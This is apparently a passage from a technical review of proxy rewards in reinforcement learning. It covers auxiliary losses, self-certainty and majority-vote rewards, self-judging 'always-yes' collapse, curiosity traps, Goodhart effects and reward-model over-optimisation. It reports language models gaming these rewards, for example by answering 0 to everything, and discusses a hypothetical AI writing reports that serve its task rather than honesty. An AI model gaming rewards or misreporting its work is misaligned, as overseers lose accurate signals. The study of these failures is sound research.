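Collapse makes a large difference to reward probe scores. An encoder pretrained on self-prediction alone scored 25.9, and adding inverse dynamics raised this to 57.3. A ten-minute probe would therefore have provided an early sign of the kind of collapse that earlier Atari researchers found after full training runs.

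The probe requires some frames with known rewards or an expert's actions, which an agent that has never succeeded doesn't have. The probe also can't separate good features from bad ones if rewards are too easy to recognise, for example because the screen flashes whenever the player scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an untrained network would then do well. All nine combinations came from one family of methods and were tested on the same nine games, so the correlation may be weaker for other methods or games.

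The reward probe is also likely to favour encoders trained to predict rewards, since it tests the same skill, so it is a fairer test of proxies that don't use reward.

### How often do self-supervised losses help?

*Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) provides the most thorough negative evidence. It keeps CURL's design, in which a self-supervised loss and the reward train the same encoder, but tests many other losses in place of CURL's. These losses train the model to match altered versions of an image, detect whether an image has been rotated or two frames swapped, reconstruct the image, or predict some combination of the next image, the action and the reward.

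On six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, 11 of the 19 approaches with a self-supervised loss failed to beat an agent that trained on randomly cropped images without one. Two of them, matching altered images with a method called SimSiam and detecting swapped frames, did worse than an agent with neither cropping nor a self-supervised loss.

No approach beat DrQ, which only alters images. Li and colleagues also searched automatically for the best mixture of losses and strength of image alteration. Searching on one task produced a mixture that did very well on that task but was weaker on others. Searching on all six tasks produced the best self-supervised agent, but it still performed worse than DrQ overall.

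The pattern changed in other environments. On seven Atari games, with 20 runs each, altering the images made the agent worse, and only reconstruction clearly improved on the ordinary agent. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, agents learned nothing useful without altered images, and simple cropping beat CURL, the searched mixture and DrQ. Li and colleagues conclude that no single self-supervised loss or image alteration is best everywhere.

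The results suggest that a loss having worked elsewhere is not enough reason to add it. Scores also rose and then fell as the cropping became more extreme.

Self-supervision may still help, though. Eight of the 19 approaches in the study beat the cropping baseline. The prediction losses covered only one step ahead, whereas SPR's advantage had depended on predicting several steps. The study did not compare world models. The robot tasks can also give a reward at every step of a good episode, so the agents had far more reward to learn from than in a task with a single reward at the end.

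The overall ranking has a weakness of its own. For each task, Li and colleagues took an agent's score, subtracted the average over all the methods tested and divided by their spread, then added up the results:

$$S_A = \sum_{e} \frac{\text{score}_{A,e} - \text{mean}_e}{\text{std}_e}.$$

This treats every task equally, but the result depends on which other methods are compared. It shows which method did better, but not by how much on any one task.

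Later work has mostly confirmed that the benefit depends on the setting. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added self-prediction to an agent's value network and found that its effect varied more between environments than the effects of the method's other components. It was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the network retain information when the reward isn't informative. If so, self-supervision should help most with sparse rewards, but the comparison by Li and colleagues provides the least evidence about that case.

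Network size may also matter. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* reports that prediction improves and stabilises learning particularly in networks with limited resources. This is hard to reconcile with the Atari pretraining results, where larger encoders gained more. Both findings could hold if a small network benefits from help in choosing what to represent during reinforcement learning, while a large one needs more data than rewards supply. No experiment here tests this explanation.

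Recent designs combine proxies with different weaknesses. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains one value network to predict the next observation, its own future features and the rewards over the next few steps. Predicting observations should prevent collapse, and predicting rewards should keep the features relevant to the task. A small extra layer between the shared features and the self-prediction target makes this loss constrain the features less directly.

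A designer still can't calculate in advance which of these losses will help on a new task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* recommends trying the auxiliary loss on that task. A fair trial needs a baseline that uses the same altered images without the self-supervised loss.

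## Can a model's own confidence or agreement replace the reward?

Most of the language-model methods so far rely on a verdict, a judge or a text that somebody else wrote. Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers have also tried to compute the reward from the model's own output.

Self-certainty rewards a model for being sure of each token as it writes. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$, it is

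$$r_{\text{cert}}(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A model that finds every next token equally likely gets 0. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, it gets 0.74 bits if it gives one of them a probability of 90%, and 2.3 bits at 99%. The reward has no upper limit, so the model can always earn more by becoming more certain.

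A majority-vote reward pays for agreement. The model answers the same question $N$ times, and each answer $a_i$ earns

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common of } a_1,\dots,a_N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program has to be able to compare the final answers, so voting suits numbers better than essays. Self-certainty works on any text.

### Sharpening what the model already believes

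Both rewards depend only on the model and its attempts. As we saw when counting the bits in a verdict, attempts that a model writes without outside tools contain no new information about the right answer, so these rewards, unlike a right-or-wrong verdict, add none.

Voting can still make a model more accurate, because a single attempt doesn't express everything the model knows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability $p$. The majority of 15 samples is right with probability

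$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k} p^k (1-p)^{15-k}.$$

At a pass rate of 0.6, the majority vote is correct 79% of the time, so it usually rewards the right answer and training raises the pass rate further. At 0.4, it is correct only 21% of the time, so it usually rewards the wrong answer and training pushes the pass rate towards zero. A reward based on the correct answer would raise the pass rate from either starting point.

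Whether voting helps overall therefore depends on the mix of questions. If 60% of them start at a pass rate of 0.6 and the rest at 0.4, the model's accuracy rises from 52% to 60% once it always gives its most common answer to each question. With the proportions reversed, its accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. The model's answers become more consistent in both cases, so a rising reward is not evidence that accuracy has improved.

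Voting works better on open-ended mathematics, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and seven wrong ones have 10% each, the right one usually wins the vote. Training on one problem can also help with others. A model that learns to work carefully on problems where its most common answer is right may become more accurate on problems where that answer is wrong. But the reward can't be used to tell whether the model has become more accurate or less.

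### Early successes

Two methods from 2025 made these rewards popular. Intuitor (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*) uses self-certainty, and test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues), uses majority votes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the work suggesting that such signals can replace verified rewards.

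An independent rerun of Intuitor shows why the idea looked promising. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, trained two base models on 7,500 mathematics problems, once with a reward for right answers and once with self-certainty. All other settings were the same. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks:

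| Model and subject | Before training | Reward for right answers | Reward for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 48.3% | 59.2% | 57.1% |
| 3B, code | 17.0% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
| 7B, mathematics | 42.6% | 67.1% | 66.5% |
| 7B, code | 9.7% | 31.5% | 38.5% |

Self-certainty nearly matched the answer key in mathematics and beat it in code.

The scores before training make these gains less impressive. On grade-school word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43% and the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 68%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so it probably lost many points for how it presented its answers. Training can fix the presentation without teaching any mathematics, and almost any reward for consistency might be enough. Rahman and colleagues also cite work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as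 correct ones, which would be hard to explain if the gains came from information in the reward.

Training with self-certainty also lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 36.9% to 24.5%, whereas the model scored 38.2% after training on right answers.

### What happens in longer runs

Rahman and colleagues tested both rewards more widely. Their study covers Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and problems from mathematics, science and algorithmic puzzles about grids and graphs. To compare rewards, they trained on 1,024 problems and based the reward on either the correct answers, self-certainty or a majority vote among 16 samples.

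Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with a trillion tokens of extra mathematical pretraining, which improved on both mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics under both rewards, even as its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science under majority voting, then collapsed after about 500 updates. The evidence that maths-specialised models can learn from votes therefore comes from one small model.

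Training length explains much of the disagreement with the early results. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table above was trained for only 66 updates, and even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't collapse under self-certainty until about update 200. When Wen and colleagues followed Intuitor for 198 updates, accuracy also rose quickly and then declined.

After Qwen2.5-3B collapses, it can derive a correct result and still give 0 as its final answer. On a science question about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength, it correctly calculates that 68.4 grams of sucrose are needed, then answers 0. On another, about the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction $k\omega$, it correctly derives $\tau_0/k$ and again answers 0. Because all the samples give the same answer, they all earn the full reward.

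The vote compares only final answers, which may be why training left the reasoning intact. Answering 0 to everything is also stable, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the answers in a group agree.

Collapse under self-certainty looked different in Wen and colleagues' longer run, where the answers grew much longer and the two most confident attempts out of eight became less likely to be right. The answers may have grown because self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a model can raise it by adding predictable text, such as a restatement of what it has just written.

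A partly wrong answer key does less damage than these results might suggest. For some problems, Rahman and colleagues replaced the right answer with the model's most common wrong one. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models, and Qwen on the puzzles, got worse once half were wrong. A corrupted key still contains some right answers. It also stays fixed during training, unlike majority votes, which change along with the model, so a model can't satisfy it by answering 0 to everything.

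It is less clear why the maths-specialised model did better. A higher pass rate at the start is probably not the main reason, because Rahman and colleagues chose problems separately for each model, spread roughly evenly from those it solved once in 16 attempts to those it solved 15 times. This selection required knowing the right answers, and it removed the problems on which a vote could only reward mistakes. Their explanation is that some models reach right answers through reasoning that doesn't support them, and so memorise answers instead of learning a method.

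Rahman and colleagues tested their explanation by changing a Llama base model before reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, followed by fine-tuning on 43,500 worked solutions with written reasoning, let the model improve under majority voting, but fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not. This supports their explanation, but the worked solutions also added a lot of outside information, since the researchers kept only those with correct final answers.

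### Other signals from inside the model

Wen and colleagues proposed a reward that they expected to be harder to exploit than self-certainty. They compute how strongly each answer would change the network if the network trained on it, and prefer answers that would change it little. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log loss on an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. Its score is

$$s(y) = -\sqrt{T}\;\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(y) \rVert_2.$$

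The method, VIGOR, ranks the eight answers to each question by this score and gives them evenly spaced rewards from $-1$ to $+1$.

The factor $\sqrt{T}$ corrects for answer length. Averaging over more tokens tends to give a smaller gradient, because their contributions partly cancel. The average gradient norm was 180 for answers of about 250 tokens and 90 for answers of about 1,000 tokens. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ makes the two almost equal. Without this factor, the smaller model learned to write longer and longer answers, and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell to 0.08%.

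With the factor, the larger model averaged 69.8% in mathematics, compared with 66.5% for self-certainty and 67.1% for the reward based on right answers. It is surprising that a signal with no information about which answers are right would do best. One likely reason is that the ranking always spreads rewards from $-1$ to $+1$, so every group contributes to the update, even when all eight answers are right or all are wrong. That could speed up learning in a run of 66 updates. In a longer run, it would also keep changing the model after it had nothing left to learn from a question.

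The gradient norm is also closer to self-certainty than it first appears. Let $z$ be the scores that the network converts into next-token probabilities $\pi$, and let $e_y$ be a vector with a 1 for the token it wrote and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\nabla_z(-\log \pi_y) = \pi - e_y.$$

If the model is certain of the token, the two vectors are equal and the gradient is zero. A model that was certain of every token would have the smallest possible gradient norm, whether or not its answers were right.

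VIGOR's ranking was informative early in training. At update 10, the smaller model's best-ranked answers were right 70.5% of the time and its worst-ranked answers 52.7%. By update 20, the gap had halved from 17.8 points to 8.9, though the order of the ranks stayed the same. Wen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to rising accuracy overall. VIGOR remained stable over the 198 updates in which Intuitor declined, but the collapse under majority voting took more than twice as long to appear, so a longer run might still show VIGOR collapsing.

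A model can also judge its own answers explicitly. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this with Command R7B, a language model from Cohere. For each instruction, another model, DeepSeek-R1, first wrote a checklist of requirements $c_1,\dots,c_K$. A judge then decided whether an answer $y$ to the instruction $x$ met each one, and the basic reward was the share it met:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(x,y,c_k), \qquad \rho(x,y,c_k) \in \{0,1\}.$$

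They measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords.

| Judge during training | Updates | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, as it changes | 400 | 55.1% |
| The original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with stabilisers | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate 20B model | 200 | 82.4% |
| Separate 120B model | 200 | 84.0% |
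| Exact rules | 200 | 87.2% |

When the model judged its own answers, it learned to approve nearly all of them, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". The same parameters produce both the answers and the judgments, so an update can raise the reward by making the judgments more lenient.

Using the original model as the judge prevented the collapse, because its grading doesn't become more lenient as the policy trains. But accuracy stayed flat, even with checklists from a stronger model. To raise accuracy, the judge also needed information that the policy lacked.

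### Letting in outside information

Dash and colleagues stabilised self-judgement partly by training the judge on examples with known labels. They also penalised "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole. With three votes per requirement, the model reached 75.6%. Adding recent answers it had labelled itself raised this to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%.

With the stabilisers, self-judgement gained about three points over the untrained model, compared with eight to ten for the separate judges. The comparison is slightly unfair because self-judgement had only 100 updates, half as many as the runs with separate judges. But 100 updates is too few to show that the stabilisers work, since the decline without them was measured over 400. The known labels and DeepSeek-R1's checklists both came from outside the model.

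In an agent task, the environment's reward can keep self-evaluation honest. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, call their method MISE. After an episode, the model looks back and marks each of its actions as useful ($+1$) or not ($-1$), and these marks supplement the sparse reward. A further reward checks the marks against the real result:

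$$r_C = 2\,\text{clip}\big(1.2 - 2\,|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{self}}|,\; 0,\; 1\big) - 1.$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ is the share of the available score that the agent earned, $p_{\text{self}}$ is the share of its actions that it marked as useful, and the clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 20% of the score and marks 80% of its actions as useful gets $-1$. If it marks 30% as useful, it gets $+1$.

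The check addresses a bias in how the model marks its own actions. In a text game about cooking a meal, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model approved 81% of its "inventory" actions, which only list what the agent is carrying. These made up 8.5% of its actions before training. Their share rose to 24.3% when the model trained on its own marks without the check, and to 14.3% with the check.

| Llama 8B, cooking game | Success on new games |
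|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% |
| Environment reward only | 24.5% |
| With self-evaluation, unchecked | 25.6% |
| With self-evaluation, checked (MISE) | 28.9% |
| With random marks | 19.0% |

Before training, the model's marks agreed with human labels on about two thirds of actions, so they were already somewhat informative. Random marks gave worse results than no marks, and deliberately reversed marks reduced success to 0.2%.

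MISE doesn't replace the reward, since it uses the environment's score both on its own and inside the check. The check is also loose because it compares two totals, so an agent that earned 30% of the score could get full marks for approving any 30% of its actions, including useless ones.

Summaries and stories have no environment score, so *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns the task into a game with an answer that the trainer knows. Its example of reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR) is SpyRL, which is based on a party game. Five copies of a model summarise a document, but one of them, the spy, receives it with a continuous 20% of the text masked. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is.

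A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise, which a program can check exactly. The writers' rewards depend on the votes. If the spy receives $m_s$ votes, writer $j$ among the other four receives $m_j$, and those four average $\bar m$, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_s - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}(m_s - \bar m) - \lambda(m_j - \bar m).$$

Suppose $\beta = \lambda = 1$, and the spy gets three votes while one other writer gets two. The spy's reward is $-2.5$, the wrongly suspected writer's is $-0.875$, and the other three writers get $+1.125$ each. To avoid suspicion, a writer has to produce a summary that doesn't look as if part of the document were missing.

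Training then alternates between writing and voting, and subtracts each role's usual reward so that the spy isn't penalized just for having less to read. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on a mathematical version of the game improved from an average of 41.4% to 50.4% on seven reasoning benchmarks with this correction, but fell to 37.5% without it.

The writing results are the best evidence for SpyRL. In a blind comparison of stories written for 400 prompts, ten PhD students preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 80% of cases on one benchmark and 85% on the other. The SpyRL model also roughly tied with one trained on scores from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, winning 48% to 49% of comparisons with GPT-4o itself as the judge.

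Much of the gain comes from the information the trainer keeps secret. On a mathematics benchmark, the full game raised accuracy from 68.2% to 79.5%, while the same game without a spy reached only 71.6%. The outside information consists of the spy's identity, which is at most $\log_2 5$ (about 2.3) bits per game, and the text that the spy can't see.

These bits train the voters directly and the writers only through the votes. When two writers have read the same document, no outside information determines which one deserves more suspicion, so that part of the reward is still the model's own opinion. That opinion was a reasonable guide in 100 games for each of two writing tasks, where writers who received more votes tended to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower. The game also has to resemble the task. After the model trained on the mathematical version, its creative writing beat the original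 model's in only 41% of comparisons.

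## When does optimising a proxy lead away from the goal?

When the reward is agreement with the majority vote among a model's own answers, a model that answers 0 to every question gets full reward without solving anything. Whether optimising a proxy can lead a policy this far from the goal depends largely on how the proxy is used in training.

An auxiliary loss carries the least risk, because it can waste capacity but does not reward the policy for pursuing the proxy. A designer can limit the waste by reducing the loss's weight as training goes on, which gives up only the help that the loss was still providing.

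A language model has less protection because its next-token predictions are also its policy, which is why imitating human solutions could make a reasoning model so much worse at mathematics. Even so, the next-token loss only trains the model to imitate its training text and doesn't reward it for finding text that is easy to predict.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A proxy reward does pay the policy to seek the proxy. The best-known example is curiosity, a bonus for transitions that the agent predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the bonus

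$$r^{\text{cur}}_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\phi$ is a network that turns images into features. In practice, they computed the squared error of the prediction, which amounts to the same thing if the predicted distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width.

One test used a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal, so it had nothing to learn from. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically ended up reaching the goal every time.

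Curiosity even worked fairly well as the only reward. Agents that never saw the score outscored random play in about 70% to 75% of Atari games, depending on the features used. One reason is that losing a life sends the agent back to the start, which it can already predict, so it earns more reward by staying alive. Burda and colleagues also suspect that game designers tend to place points where players will find something new. Atari games may therefore make curiosity look safer than it is. In a few of them, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. In two-player Pong, two curious agents kept up rallies so long that the emulator malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours.

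The bonus fails when something in the environment stays unpredictable. Suppose a television in the maze shows one of 32 equally likely pictures each time the agent presses a button. A perfect model can only give each picture a probability of 1/32, so every press earns 5 bits. The corridors earn bonuses too, but only until the model has learned them. With a bonus weight of 0.01, a press is worth 0.05. At a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth

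$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.99} = 5,$$

while reaching the exit is worth at most 1.

Burda and colleagues built this trap by adding a television to their maze and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal every time. They designed the experiment to produce the problem, which they hadn't seen in their games, so the result shows that the trap works but not how common it is. They point out that anything the model can't learn, for example because the agent sees only part of the scene, has the same effect even if it isn't truly random.

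Making the bonus smaller only partly solves the problem. In the example, a weight below about 0.0017 makes an exit 15 steps away worth more than the television. But until the agent has found the exit, the bonus is its only reward, and the television gives a larger bonus than familiar corridors at any weight.

Researchers have therefore tried to change what the bonus measures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several attempts, and *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) proposes another, which learns similar features for consecutive frames.

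| Change to the bonus | Why the television stops paying | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for errors that shrink | Errors on random pictures never shrink | Slow progress earns little, even on something worth learning |
| Use features that reveal the agent's own actions | The features leave out what the agent can't affect | Fails if the agent can change the channel |
| Pay for rarely visited states | The pictures become familiar | Impractical to count when nearly every state is new |
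| Give consecutive frames similar features | The pictures end up with nearly the same features, which are easy to predict | May also hide real events that last only a frame or two |

A designer can also keep the bonus as it is and limit its influence. Fading it out means lowering its weight to zero during training, so that the last stage optimises the task reward alone. The designer has to guess the schedule, though, and an agent that hasn't found the exit when the bonus runs out is back to an update of zero. A constraint is more flexible. The agent maximises curiosity only among policies whose average task return stays above some minimum:

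$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r^{\text{cur}}_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \ge J_{\min}.$$

This protects a skill the agent already has, but it requires reliable estimates of the task return. It also offers no protection before the first success, when every policy the agent has tried has a return of zero. Potential-based shaping needs neither a schedule nor a constraint, but most curiosity bonuses don't have the required form.

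### Wishful thinking

Reward can also do harm when it trains the part of a system that perceives the world. Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, imagines a brain in which every bad experience adjusts all the connections to make that experience less likely to recur. A camper called Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards, Ned is less keen on camping in the outback, as intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

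The same thing can happen in an agent that practises inside a learned world model. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, $\psi$ those of the world model, and $\hat r_\psi$ the reward that the world model predicts. The policy's objective is the predicted return,

$$\hat J(\theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Changing $\theta$ to raise $\hat J$ makes the agent choose actions that the model predicts will go well, but changing $\psi$ to raise it makes the model predict that every action will go well, whatever happens in the real environment.

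Dreamer-style agents avoid this because the predicted return trains only the policy. Rewards affect Dreamer's world model only as prediction targets, so the model has to predict negative rewards as accurately as positive ones.

The argument applies less strongly to agents like UNREAL, where the policy gradient also trains the layers that process images. The environment computes their reward, so an agent that learns to overlook spiders still gets bitten, and training corrects the mistake. The danger is greatest when the same parameters produce both the behaviour and the estimate of how good it is, as in the language model that learned to approve nearly all its own answers.

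Even with separate training, the policy can still seek out imagined situations where the world model overestimates the reward. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 keep playing the real game, which eventually corrects their models' errors. Dreamer 4's policy trained entirely inside its model, so it didn't get this correction. Separate training may also lead the model to miss small but important details, like the one-pixel ball in Video Pinball, because it learns only to predict. Byrnes notes that brains seem to compromise, since some higher visual areas appear to have their own reward signal for noticing important things, whether good or bad.

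Byrnes uses songbirds to argue more generally that different parts of a brain can need different rewards. The part that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that decides whether to practise should get more when it sounds worse, because a poor singer needs the practice. Rewarding improvement instead would fail for a bird that sings badly and improves slowly, since practice would bring it little reward.

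Byrnes applies this to a future AI system that designs solar panels and reports to people on its work. If the same reward trains both the designing and the reporting, the system may learn to write whatever advances the design. Byrnes would reward the reports separately for being clear and honest, but admits to having no specific plan for doing so. OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is a related separation: automated graders don't see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. However, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders had accidentally seen it during some of the training of recent models.

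### Why a correlation weakens under selection

Designers usually pick a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the data they have. According to Goodhart's law, this correlation tends to break down once people or programs optimise the proxy.

Random error is enough to weaken it. Suppose an answer has true quality $X$, and the proxy score is $X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if both are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $s$ is

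$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z = s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the score is noise. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all answers, but only 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores, because these answers have similar scores and differ mainly in how much of the score is noise.

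Selecting on the proxy still helps. The top 1% by proxy score are on average 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 2.7 for the top 1% by true quality. With this kind of noise, stronger selection becomes less efficient but never makes the result worse.

For the result to get worse, the proxy has to fail badly on answers with extreme scores. Suppose the proxy measures quality perfectly except that one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw. Such an answer scores 5 standard deviations above the average but is only as good as an average answer. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.99. If a model writes $n$ answers and we keep the one with the highest score, we get:

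| Number of answers | Chance that an exploit wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 0.0 |

Quality rises and then falls back to its starting level. A designer who checked the proxy on a few hundred ordinary answers might never see the flaw.

Gao and colleagues use a classification with four types of Goodhart effect. The regressional type comes from plain noise in the proxy. The extremal type occurs when optimisation takes the policy outside the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but not beyond a certain length. In the causal type, the proxy and the goal share a cause. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, adding words to a poor answer raises its length without improving it. The adversarial type requires a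 policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

### When is a proxy unhackable?

Could a designer find a proxy that is safe however hard the policy optimises it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost impossible. They call two reward functions hackable if they disagree about the order of at least one pair of policies, so that

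$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable as long as cleaning each room is all or nothing.

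Optimising the proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One robot might always clean the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 against 0.5, but the second has the higher true value, at 1.5 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which means some policy together with every small variation on it. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if

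- one of them gives every policy the same return, or
- both put all the policies in the same order.

The paper's abstract mentions only the first case. Potential-based shaping is an example of the second.

The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Two different weighted sums of the same quantities can agree everywhere only if they always rise and fall together. Otherwise, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

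Looking only at policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains all the small variations. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies. But gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously, so the impossibility result is more relevant.

A hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice, because under this definition one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also cite an experimental study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a guarantee for nearly every proxy, but a designer can't use it to tell which proxies are dangerous.

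Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition that separates dangerous proxies from harmless ones better. They start from a base policy and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy visits. Reward hacking then means that the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

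*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The less strict definition may be too lenient in some cases. For example, the exploits in the table above wouldn't count because they are exactly as good as an average answer, even though choosing them loses the entire gain.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

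The most careful measurements of over-optimisation come from studies of reward models, networks that learn from people's comparisons which of two answers a person would prefer. Tracking true quality during training would take a great many new human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers.

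The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the original model has an exact formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The distance is 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed the curve

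$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gain returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the score peaks at 4 nats ($n \approx 148$) and returns to its starting value at 16 nats ($n \approx 24$ million). With a proxy like this one, best-of-$n$ therefore does serious damage only when $n$ is very large.

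Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

which peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The curve can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the KL divergence can't be used to compare how strongly two methods optimise.

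Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. A larger policy started from a better score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

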